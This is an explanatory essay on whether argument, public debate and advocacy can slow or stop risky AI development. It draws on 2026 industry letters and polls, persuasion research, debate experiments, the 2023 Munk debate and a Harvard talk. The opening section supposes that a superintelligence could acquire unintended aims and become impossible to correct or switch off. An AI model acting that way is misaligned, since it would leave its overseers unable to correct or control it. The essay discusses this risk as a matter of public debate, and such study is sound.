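# Can public debate stop the development of risky AI? Persuasion, conviction and the campaigns to slow AI

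## What it would take for argument to stop a technology

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Most versions of the worry concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Developers train modern AI systems by adjusting an enormous number of internal connections until the outputs improve, rather than writing out the behaviour line by line, and they only partly understand the result. People who fear the worst expect that a superintelligence trained this way could end up with aims its makers never intended, and that nobody would then be able to correct it or switch it off. Sceptics reply that such systems are a long way off, or that engineers will learn to keep them obedient as the work goes on.

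A small number of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, which compete with developers in China. By 2026 some of the alarm came from inside these companies. In July, more than 1,100 of their employees, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower gains in AI capabilities and listed loss of control of AI systems among the dangers, along with cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported for the Associated Press that President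 Donald Trump had pushed back because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage.

Whether these people can stop or slow the development of dangerous AI by persuading others depends first on what they are asking for.

### Slowdown, pause and ban

A slowdown makes AI development slower, a pause halts it temporarily, and a ban legally prohibits some kind of AI. The differences matter to the people involved. In November 2026, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then argued for slowing down. He argued against a pause on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that developers can build it safely.

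The clearest example of a proposed ban is a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets conditions for lifting it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that over 50,000 people had signed the statement. Such a prohibition would not cover weaker systems, so a person could consistently support it and use a chatbot every day.

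The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for less than any of this. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) described its language as careful and slightly vague.

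Some writers use "slowing down" for nearly the whole range. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, used the phrase for three things: slower AI progress in general, for instance because funding fell; a shift of effort from riskier work to other work; and a halt to whole categories of work until people could be strongly confident of their safety. A halt of that last kind would be permanent for a system that nobody could ever make safe.

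### Debate and discussion

In a debate, each side defends a fixed position and tries to win, usually before an audience. The stated aim of a discussion is to understand a question or settle it together, with no winner. University teaching materials make much the same distinction. In *Exploring the Differences Between Dialogue, Discussion, and Debate*, a handout from the University of Michigan's Program on Intergroup Relations, people in a debate try to "succeed or win" while people in a discussion seek answers and solutions. Wageningen University's *Conversation types* adds dialogue (working towards shared understanding) and deliberation (weighing options and trade-offs to reach a better decision). Neither has a winner, so both count as discussion in the broad sense.

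The format might matter because a debater who admits to an audience that the other side has a point weakens their own side, while in a discussion the same admission is progress. The University of Dayton describes debaters as opponents who may work to understand each other, but only well enough to expose the weaknesses in each other's positions.

A public debate about AI has advantages for persuading listeners, since a contest draws a crowd and the crowd hears both cases challenged. But the format gives an opponent, such as the head of an AI company or a prominent sceptical scientist, strong reasons to stand firm. These are reasons to expect debate to persuade listeners more than opponents, though only experiments can show whether this difference exists and how large it is.

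### From hearing an argument to stopping a project

Suppose somebody makes a good case, in whatever format. For that case to stop or slow a dangerous project by persuasion, several things have to happen:

1. A person hears the argument and follows it.
2. The person believes it.
3. The person gives it priority over other concerns.
4. The person favours a particular remedy.
5. The person has power over the decision, or moves someone who has.
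6. The people with that power act together.

Psychologists have described persuasion as a sequence like this for decades. The social psychologist William McGuire counted twelve steps, from exposure to a message through attention, comprehension, agreement and memory to a decision, an action and finally a settled habit. According to the summary in The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm*, each step depends on success at all the earlier ones. A campaign that draws attention still fails if nobody can understand its message, and even a clear message can fail if the position is too extreme for people to accept.

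The percentages in this example are invented, only to show how losses multiply. If 1,000 people start and 70% of those remaining get through each of the first five steps, then 700 hear the argument, 490 believe it, 343 give it priority, 240 favour the same remedy, and 168 have power or reach someone who does. Most people get through each step, but five-sixths are lost over the five. If only 5% get through the fifth step, which is probably generous for access to power, 12 people remain. Raising belief from 70% to 90% would be a major success for any campaign, but it would increase that number only to about 15.

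Public health researchers call this idea the "hierarchy of effects" and have used real campaigns to test its prediction that fewer people reach each later stage. In *From awareness to behaviour*, Kite, Gale and colleagues (2018) followed adults in New South Wales, Australia, through three surveys in 12 months during a mass media campaign about overweight and obesity. In the second survey, 81% agreed that small increases in physical activity would lower their risk of chronic disease, but only 31% intended to be more active within the next month. An earlier evaluation found that the campaign raised knowledge but had no effect on behaviour.

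The same data also suggest that people do not always follow the chain in order. People who found the campaign easy to understand tended to have more favourable attitudes and more confidence in their ability to change, whether or not they had passed through the steps in between. Later, 52% reported trying to exercise more over the previous six months, well above the share who had reported a plan for the coming month. One marketing scholar cited by Kite and colleagues wanted to abandon the model. The chain is more useful as a list of places where a campaign can fail than as a prediction of the order in which any one person will move through the steps.

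Americans seem fairly far along in the first two steps on AI. In the October 2026 poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

It is harder to tell from such figures which concerns matter most to people. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), the pollster's own account, reports that the same proportion, eight in ten, favor protecting American workers. A truck driver in rural Minnesota told the Associated Press that they were most concerned about job losses, including their own. People can think AI is moving too fast without having extinction in mind, and the 64% includes them as well as those who fear extinction.

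### Believing in a danger and choosing a remedy

People skip the choice of remedy more readily than any other step. In a commentary on the 2023 Munk Debate, where four scientists publicly debated whether AI poses an existential threat, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes observed that people in public arguments often treat "this is a big problem" as almost the same statement as "the government should do something drastic about it, probably ban it". But someone can think alcoholism is a big problem without wanting to return to Prohibition, the American ban on alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933, or worry about misinformation and still want free speech.

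Byrnes thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, but still weakly opposed a recent proposal by others to ban large AI training runs.

A person can consistently accept that AI is dangerous and still not support a ban. A claim about danger concerns how AI systems will behave, while a case for a ban must also show that governments could enforce it, that the work would not simply move to less careful developers, and that the benefits lost would be smaller than the harm avoided. A speaker can fully convince an audience of the danger without addressing any of those further points. Confusing the two claims can also weaken the warning, because a listener who dislikes bans and hears every warning as a demand for one has a reason to reject it.

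Polls show that many people worry about AI without being committed to stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 survey in which most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but wanted development to slow rather than stop. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. The institute campaigns for restraint, so its figures should be treated with some caution. The two shares add up to well over 100%, so many respondents must have supported both a slowdown and a pause, and probably have not yet chosen between them.

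A further obstacle is that people who are persuaded may lack the power to act. In the Associated Press poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on AI, but few respondents thought either major party had an advantage in handling the subject, so a worried voter has no obvious way to vote on it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), leading developers were converging on the view that progress might soon make a slowdown necessary, but no single lab could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by going ahead whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all held back, so convincing each company separately does not solve the problem.

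Some ways of stopping a technology don't require every step in the chain. Grace pointed out that campaigners can try to get researchers and funders to stop without convincing them, by negotiating with them, paying them or criticizing them publicly. A norm can also spread beyond the people who accept the reasons for it. If enough people thought AI research was shameful, others would avoid it to escape the stigma, and different governments might pass similar rules without signing a treaty. In the invented example, the people who dropped out early could still end up behaving as if they had been convinced.

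### Can people be convinced at all?

Many people who took the danger seriously used to think the first two steps were hopeless. In December 2022 Grace collected the reasons that friends and colleagues gave for not trying to slow AI down. One was that a slowdown would require convincing a massive number of people, and that it is "practically impossible" to convince AI professors of the risk, let alone any real fraction of humanity. People who gave this reason saw the argument as so sophisticated that only an intellectual elite could appreciate it. Others expected the attempt to backfire. Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, predicted that a campaign for regulation would fail because voters, politicians and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases, and that it would teach AI researchers to see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites.

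Grace answered that convincing people "doesn't seem that hard". Grace's best supporting evidence is a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity. If that is right, a large part of the profession already took the possibility seriously, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI professors can't be persuaded. But the survey measured what researchers thought. It doesn't show that an argument changed their minds, and researchers can give that answer and still continue their work.

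Other observations came from everyday life. A makeup artist ranted at length about the dangers of advanced AI. A driver in Santiago agreed enthusiastically and had a copy of *Homo Deus*, Yuval Noah Harari's book about humanity's future, open on the front seat. Conversations with Uber drivers went well, and so, more or less, did one with a therapist. This is weak evidence, because nobody recorded what these people believed beforehand or a month later, and a driver can easily agree with a passenger without being convinced.

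The essay also credits early writers on the subject, such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, with persuading a fair number of people, its author included, even though nobody had yet written a compelling and accessible case that took less than two hours to read. That is a fair reason to think better writing could persuade more people, but it counts only successes, since readers who were not persuaded left no trace. The essay's list of evidence also includes the many people from the AI safety community who had gone on to work at, or even run, organisations that advance AI, and who presumably already thought it risky. Their example shows that people can come to believe in the danger and still build the technology.

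Grace called the overall view "pretty non-confident" and said things might be different in China. Grace guessed that sceptics who won't change their minds are concentrated in intellectual circles close to the AI risk community, especially on Twitter, and that people with less status at stake are easier to persuade. The 2026 polls fit that guess better than the pessimists' view, at least for the United States and for a general worry about control. The polls don't show how much of the worry came from argument and how much from watching the technology improve.

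A campaign may not need to convince the public. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would be enough for "a decent slow-down", but added, "I don't have much evidence for this." A little evidence has since appeared. By the summer of 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was speaking of a need to slow AI development, as Axios reported, and Amodei's call followed in September. The essay contains simple models of AI races in which speeding up is often a mistake even for a developer who thinks only of its own side. But the leaders who now favour a slowdown are asking governments and rival companies to join them, so much of the remaining difficulty is at the sixth step.

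## How arguing a side changes the people who argue it

Preparing to argue for a position can lead a speaker to believe it, an effect called self-persuasion. This could happen to some of the people with the power to slow AI, such as the heads of AI companies, because they also argue about it in public. If the effect is strong, a public debate could leave a company head more certain that the work should continue. It would also affect the opposing campaigner.

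One explanation is that people who have to defend a position look for arguments on that side and so find more of them, then forget how one-sided the search was when they judge how strong the position is. Suppose a question has six good arguments on each side. A debater who spends most of the time on one side might find five arguments for it and two against. The imbalance comes from where the debater looked, but the debater can easily mistake it for evidence that the side is stronger.

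Irving Janis and Bert King offered nearly the same explanation in the 1950s, after finding that people who improvised a speech for a view they rejected moved towards it more than people who only heard a speech or read one out. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) proposed a different one in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*. They had students spend an hour on dull tasks with spools and pegs, then paid some of them to tell the next participant that it had been fun. On a scale from −5 to +5, students who received one dollar later rated the tasks at +1.35 for enjoyment, against −0.05 for those who received twenty dollars and −0.45 for those who had not told anyone the tasks were fun. In this account, people feel uneasy about having said something they don't believe, and they can relieve the unease by changing their minds. Students paid twenty dollars would have felt less uneasy because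 the money was reason enough to have said it. If that is right, a highly paid spokesperson should be less prone to self-persuasion than a volunteer.

### Four debating competitions

Laboratory studies don't show whether experienced speakers are also swayed by the side they argue. The effect is hard to isolate outside the laboratory because people mostly argue for what they already believe. Debating competitions avoid this problem by assigning sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) ran field experiments at four international competitions, two in person in Munich and Rotterdam and two online, run by organisers in Amsterdam and London. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions (the statements up for debate), on subjects such as geoengineering, free movement in the European Union and the break-up of large technology companies. Most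 of the debaters were students, and the average debater had more than two years of experience.

In this format, two teams of two argue for the motion and two argue against it. They get 15 minutes to prepare, without research, and then debate for about an hour. The debaters filled in a survey at the start of the tournament, another after preparing for each debate, and a third after the debate ended, before they knew who had won.

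The researchers measured beliefs in three ways. First, debaters estimated the probability that a factual statement helpful to one side was true. For a motion regretting free movement in the EU, the statement was that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel. Second, debaters estimated the probability that teams supporting the motion would win at least half of the parallel debates, excluding their own debate so that confidence in their own skill would not affect the estimate. Third, they divided up to €10 of the researchers' money between a neutral charity and one whose work suited one side of the motion.

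A debater in a competitive mood might exaggerate, so the researchers paid for honest probabilities. Let *r* be the reported probability in percent, and let *R* be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The debater's chance of winning a cash prize was then:

1 − (*R* − *r*/100)²

A debater who wants the prize money does best by reporting exactly what they believe. Suppose they think a statement is 63% likely to be true. If they report 63%, their chance of winning the prize is 86.3% if the statement is true and 60.3% if it is false, which averages 76.7% when weighted by their own belief. If they report 89%, those chances become 98.8% and 20.8%, and the average drops to 69.9%.

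At the start of the tournaments the two sides' factual beliefs matched. Fifteen minutes of preparation were enough to separate them.

| Measure | Gap between the sides before the debate | Gap after the debate | Gap before the debate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points | 0.26 |
| Confidence in the side | 5.9 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points | 0.23 |
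| Donations | 0.10 steps on a nine-step scale | 0.20 steps | 0.05 |

The last column gives the effect size, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Two of the three gaps are about 0.25. The gap in donations before the debate was too small to distinguish from chance.

These shifts are modest. Averaged over the three measures, the effect was about 21% of the average in comparable laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that the laboratory effects are larger because journals favour striking results and laboratory researchers pick unusually divisive topics. A seven-point gap also can't explain much of the disagreement between a scientist who thinks an AI catastrophe is nearly impossible and one who thinks it likely.

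The averages hide large differences between topics. The effect on factual beliefs was 0.58 standard deviations for a motion on funding geoengineering, but only 0.08 for one on ending public funding for science with no immediate benefit. These figures don't show how large the effect would be for a motion about superintelligence.

### After an hour of argument

The two sides did not measurably move back together after hearing each other's case. The gap in factual beliefs shrank slightly and the other two gaps grew slightly, but all three changes were small enough to be due to chance. Debaters reported their confidence after the debate only at the online competitions, where the confidence gap had been 6.9 points beforehand. The experiment had about a four-in-five chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so it could have missed a smaller narrowing. About 80% of the factual gap remained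 on the second day of the online competitions.

The debaters became no less attached to their own side even though they learned more of the opposing case. At the online competitions, the average number of arguments they could name for the other side rose from 2.8 before the debate to 3.5 afterwards, and their own side's share of all the arguments they named fell from 57% to 54.5%.

The debates did narrow the division between debaters with different politics. Before speaking, debaters whose politics matched the motion were 4.6 points more inclined than the rest to believe the facts that supported it, whichever side they had to argue. Afterwards the difference was 1.4 points, and the political difference in donations fell by more than three-quarters. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement persists when a debate keeps reinforcing it, and many of these debaters had just spent an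 hour arguing against their own politics. The result is fairly good news for argument in general, if not for debate, because people changed their views on a question they were not trying to win.

The online competitions offered a prize for accuracy, sometimes €5 and sometimes €50. The larger prize made practically no difference to the factual gap. The gap in confidence was 5 points with the larger prize and 9 with the smaller one, but that difference could be chance. If debaters had knowingly slanted their answers to suit their side, a prize ten times as large should have discouraged them, so most of them probably believed what they reported.

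More experienced debaters showed a smaller factual gap but were just as biased about which side would win. The factual gap was about 4 points among those with more than the median number of years in debating, and 10 among the others. The competitions' judges, themselves experienced debaters, expected the bias. They predicted a factual gap of 10.5 points at the online competitions, where the actual gap was 7.8, and predicted the gap in confidence to within a point.

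The experiments partly support the lopsided-search explanation. After preparing, debaters had on average almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44% of the effect on confidence but only 14% of the effect on factual beliefs, and even those figures rest on strong statistical assumptions. Something else must also affect factual beliefs. People may come to believe their case because sincere speakers are more convincing. Debaters whose earlier beliefs happened to suit their side scored slightly higher with the judges, though the statistical evidence is weak.

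### Can speakers correct for it?

Lawyers need to argue for a client and still predict realistically whether the client will win. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested whether law students could do both. In groups of three, 391 students acted out a Supreme Court hearing on insider trading, with one student arguing for the government, one for the defendant and one acting as a judge. They then predicted how the real court would rule. Half of those who had argued for the government expected the government to win, compared with 40% of those who had acted as judges and a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant.

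Most of these students had learned their role less than an hour before. One class had known its roles for five days, and its gap was about the same size. The comparison was not randomised, but it provides no evidence that the bias keeps growing with time, which matters for people who have argued about AI for years.

Spamann also showed half the students in two of the classes a message asking them to step back from their role as advocates and answer as a "neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points among students who saw the message and 31 points among those who didn't, counting all the classes that learned their roles on the day. Chance could easily explain that difference. A moderator's request that two AI experts set their positions aside for a moment would probably have little effect.

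A more demanding exercise eliminated the bias in a 1997 experiment that Spamann describes. Linda Babcock and colleagues had people write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. The participants were not lawyers and their dispute was about facts, not law, so the exercise might not work as well for professional advocates. But it makes sense if a one-sided search is part of the problem, because it makes people look at the other side. Arguing the opposite case outright, as participants in a 2026 experiment did with a chatbot, would go further.

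### Speakers who chose their side

The experiments apply to AI debates only by analogy. The competition debaters had no public record on the motion, and everyone in the room knew that their sides had been assigned at random. Public figures who debate AI, such as the heads of AI companies, choose their sides, have usually held them for years and may lose standing if they back down.

With real advocates, it is hard to tell whether arguing for a side shaped their beliefs or their beliefs led them to that side. Practising lawyers' predictions tend to favour their own clients, but Spamann notes that lawyers have some choice over which side they work for. Similarly, an executive who is confident that engineers can control superintelligence may have joined the company because of that confidence, and a campaigner may have started campaigning out of fear. Arguing might have strengthened either belief,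 or had little effect on it.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested whether arguing against their own view changes people's attitudes more when they feel they chose to do it. Their study, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, involved 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Some wrote an essay against their own view, arguing for higher tuition fees according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Others wrote about something neutral. Writing against their own view did shift people's attitudes. Festinger's theory predicts a larger shift in people who feel they wrote freely, because they have no outside pressure to blame. But reminding participants that the task was voluntary made no significant difference.

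So self-persuasion does not seem to depend on a feeling of free choice. But these participants chose only whether to write, and the researchers picked the side they argued. An advocate who already agrees with the case has less room to move towards it and perhaps more reason to resist moving away.

Studies of commitment come closer to showing that resistance. In *Information Processing and Commitment*, Falk and Zimmermann (2018) asked some people to write down a first estimate before they received further information. They then neglected the new information, which made their final answers less accurate. Falk and Zimmermann attribute this to an inner wish to be consistent, which would mean that people can hold to a first answer even without an audience.

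An audience probably adds to the pressure to stay consistent. In an earlier experiment, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) found that people value consistency in others and expect others to value it in them. A scientist who has told a newspaper that fears of AI are absurd has made an early commitment and has a reputation for consistency to protect. Neither experiment involved a career or a company, so the size of the effect on such a scientist is unknown.

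*The effects of social feedback on private opinions* draws on the psychologist Herbert Kelman's distinction between public conformity, a change in what people say, and private acceptance, a change in what they believe. An executive could be persuaded by an argument without admitting it to shareholders, or could call for caution in public without having changed their mind. The debating experiments avoided this problem by collecting confidential answers and paying for accuracy, but nobody does this for participants in televised debates about AI.

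If early commitment is much of what makes people hard to persuade, the best time to raise the danger with a politician or an executive would be before they have taken a public position on it. But invitations to debate usually go to people who already have one.

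## What public debates and talks do to their audiences

On 22 June 2023, four AI experts debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out audience in Toronto, as part of the Canadian series Munk Debates. Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of Mila, a research institute in Montreal, argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, so the audience could not decide by siding with the better-qualified team.

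According to Karl von Wendt's summary in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), Tegmark put the existential risk from AI above 10%, while LeCun thought it was about as small as the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity. LeCun also disagreed with Mitchell. He thought superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future but that nobody would build an unsafe one, while Mitchell expected AI to stay below human level for a long time.

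The audience votes before and after a Munk Debate, and the side that gains support wins, even if most people still disagree with it. Before the AI debate, 67% supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Support fell to 64% and opposition rose to 36%, so LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won by three percentage points.

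Sources give the swing as either 3 or 4 points. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the organisers' results page, puts it at 3. An earlier version of the page, which a commenter copied under von Wendt's post, announced a 4% gain next to the same rounded percentages. Rounding could explain the difference. For example, a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is 3.8 points, which rounds to 4, but the rounded percentages, 67 and 64, are 3 points apart.

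A bigger problem is that nobody outside the organisation knows how many people voted by email. If 500 did, and they were a random sample of the audience, sampling error alone would be about four points either way. People who answer such emails are probably not a random sample. The vote is therefore poor evidence that either side gained anything, though it suggests there was no large swing. The motion was also only about the danger, not about any remedy, and Byrnes thought the debaters kept failing to separate the two.

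### Net shift and gross shift

A news item from Munk Debates (2023) reported that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions, but that figure is the net shift, which is the change in one side's total. The organisers did not measure the gross shift, which is the number of people who switched in either direction.

In an audience of 1,000, support for the motion would have fallen from 670 people to 640. The organisers would have announced the same result whether 30 supporters changed their minds and nobody else did, or 360 supporters and all 330 opponents switched sides.

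A more realistic possibility is that the two teams were equally persuasive, so that the same share *x* of each camp switched. The larger camp then loses more people than it gains. For a swing of four points:

0.67*x* − 0.33*x* = 0.04, so *x* ≈ 12%

About 79 supporters switch to opposing the motion and 39 opponents switch to supporting it, so the motion loses a net 40 votes. With a swing of three points, *x* is about 9%. Bengio and Tegmark could have lost this way even if each side convinced the same share of the other's camp. If they won over 30 or more of the 330 opponents, they convinced a larger share than LeCun and Mitchell did and still lost by three points.

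This doesn't show that they did. LeCun and Mitchell may have been more persuasive, and there is no way to tell without knowing how many people changed sides in each direction.

Intelligence Squared, an American series with a similar format, has collected such counts since 2012. *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 of its events, lists six in which the official winner persuaded a smaller share of its opponents and of the undecided than the loser did. One was a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous. The side arguing that they are began with 57% of the audience, against 25% opposed and 18% undecided. It persuaded 44% of its opponents and lost 26% of its own supporters, but because it had more supporters to lose, it finished one point down while the other side gained ten. About a quarter of the audience switched sides, so a small net shift can occur even when many people change their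 minds.

### Popular positions tend to lose ground

After the economist Robin Hanson debated a fellow economist, Bryan Caplan, the audience favoured Caplan's position less strongly than before. Hanson suspected a general pattern and compiled the results of 27 Intelligence Squared debates. *Why Refuse To Debate* reports that the side with less support at the start almost always gained. Drutman (2016), in *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, found the same tendency in 119 debates, most clearly on science and technology. In the 88 debates covered by *Winning a Debate*, the side in favour of the motion began with at least 60% support seven times and lost six of those debates. These samples come from one series and partly overlap, so they don't count as independent confirmations. Even so, on this pattern the Toronto motion, which started with 67% support, was likely to lose.

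Equal rates of switching would produce this pattern, but Tabarrok (2009), in *Debating Economics*, doubted that they explain it. If argument always worked that way, opinion on every question would drift towards an even split, but people agree that the moon is not made of blue cheese. Tabarrok added that rational listeners should not expect new information to push them in a predictable direction, because they could have moved that way already, so a rational audience split 30 to 70 before a debate should, averaged over many debates, be split 30 to 70 afterwards.

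Tabarrok guessed that many "undecided" voters were lying. In one audience, 30% claimed to be undecided about whether it is wrong to pay for sex, and most of them apparently made up their minds that evening. This explanation doesn't fit the Munk Debate well, because its percentages add up to 100 without any undecided voters. Hanson guessed instead that when a position gets half of a long, high-profile event, listeners come to see it as closer to equally plausible. If so, the effect comes from the format and would help whichever side the audience had taken less seriously, regardless of its merits.

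Hanson concluded that people on the favoured side should avoid debates, at least when they can refuse without much publicity. Most Americans say that AI development is too fast, so people who warn about AI may now be the favoured side in many debates, and the head of an AI company may have more to gain from debating than they do. The wording of the motion could reverse this, because a motion to ban superintelligence might start with much less support than a motion that AI is dangerous.

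Drutman's figures suggest that a swing the size of the Munk debate's is small. Among people who took a side, the average shift towards the winner was 10.3 percentage points. The median was 15.3 points on science and technology and 7.6 on politics, perhaps because audiences know less about scientific questions and have fewer party loyalties to guide them. These figures overstate the effect of debates because the winner is by definition the side that gained, so the average shift would be above zero even if everybody filled in the second ballot at random.

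### What wins the vote

*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) compared the winners and losers of 108 Intelligence Squared debates. Each debate opened with a seven-minute statement from each speaker, followed by about half an hour of open discussion and short closing remarks. The researchers looked for words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side then used at least twice, and found about ten per debate. Winners took up more of their opponents' points than losers did, usually to challenge them. They also tended to spend less of the discussion on the points they had prepared.

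A statistical model that used these patterns picked the winner 63% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Counts of laughter and applause predicted the winner 60% of the time, and the amount each side spoke did not help. So a speaker who answers the other side has a modest advantage over one who repeats a prepared case. *Winning on the Merits* (2017), a study of how content and style affect results in the same debate series, cautions that the series' speakers and audiences are more educated than those at most public debates.

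A debater can answer the other side without having the better case. In a post for Econlib (2020), written after winning a debate on immigration, Caplan called the before-and-after vote "deeply flawed". A debater who defends a position that nobody in the room holds can't lose. Caplan suspected that the next biggest advantage is an argument that the audience has rarely heard, understands at once and likes the sound of, because obvious arguments have already affected the first vote and listeners lose track of long ones.

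Von Wendt, who admits to being heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark, explains the Munk result similarly. In von Wendt's view, their arguments were hard for newcomers to follow, while Mitchell could say that people have always been afraid of new technology. Von Wendt also thought that Mitchell's flat dismissal of the danger made LeCun look moderate. The replies to the post give reason to be wary of this kind of analysis. One commenter thought that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and that Tegmark had relied on straw men, but still moved towards Bengio, mostly because the other team had only said things the commenter already knew and agreed with.

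### A talk at Harvard

One of Caplan's readers suggested that organisers ask people how confident they are, as a percentage, and not just which side they prefer. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did nearly that at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, spoke for about 13 minutes on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. The event was not a debate, because nobody on stage was trying to beat Soares.

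Attendees answered the same anonymous survey on their phones before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys.

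The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The researchers matched each person's two answers and found that 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. Familiarity with the subject made a large difference.

| How much people had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
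| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about it. The groups started with similar estimates, so the people who knew least were not just catching up with everyone else. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. It is equally plausible that the experts had already heard all the arguments. Only two experts changed their estimates, which could well be chance.

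The newcomers' shift is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to persuade the public, but the evidence is thin. Nine people raised their estimates. Everyone had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and their average estimate beforehand was already about three times AI researchers' average answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey (16.2%, with a median of 5%). There was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel they ought to agree a little more. Soares gave the talk and also co-wrote the study. Attendees reported their prior familiarity only at the end, so some of those most surprised by the talk may have decided afterwards that they had known little.

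Support fell in Toronto, with an opponent on stage, and rose at Harvard without one. The opponent may not explain the difference, because the events were nearly three years apart, with different audiences and different questions. The fall in Toronto also may not have been real.

A rise from 50% to 57% also makes little practical difference, because somebody who thinks there is an even chance of catastrophe already has enough reason to want action. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority had little room to grow and went from 93% to 96%, although the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. The same talk might serve Soares's aims better with people who start at 2%, but they are unlikely to attend unless they are required to.

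### Whether the effect lasts

Nobody surveyed the Harvard audience again a week later. The best evidence on how long such effects last comes from televised election debates. *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?* (Le Pennec and Pons, 2019) uses surveys from 62 elections in ten countries. Each day before an election, interviewers asked different people how they planned to vote, and after the election they asked the same people how they had voted. If a debate helps viewers make up their minds, people interviewed just after it should be more likely to vote as they said they would than people interviewed just before it.

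Le Pennec and Pons studied 56 debates in 31 elections and found no effect on whether people's stated voting plans matched their eventual votes, even among those who said they had watched. The share of people whose plans matched their votes rose by 17 percentage points over the last 60 days of a campaign, but the average debate accounted for at most 3% of that rise, or about half a point. The method would have detected a debate that pushed some viewers one way and others the opposite way, so opposing shifts cancelling out can't explain the result.

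Debates may well have an effect that quickly disappears. Le Pennec and Pons cite a laboratory study of a 2004 presidential debate in which viewers' opinions of the candidates changed a lot immediately afterwards. Their own surveys found no effect, but they measured voting intentions one to three days after a debate. If audiences at AI debates are similar, a second vote taken before people leave the hall measures opinion when it most favours whoever did well.

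Elections are an imperfect comparison because voters have party loyalties and have heard about the candidates for months, while many people have never heard a full argument about AI and extinction. Candidate debates in some low-income democracies, where voters had little political information, did substantially affect how people voted. That fits the larger shift among newcomers at Harvard, and it suggests that an AI debate would most affect people who know little about the subject, a group that will shrink as AI gets more coverage.

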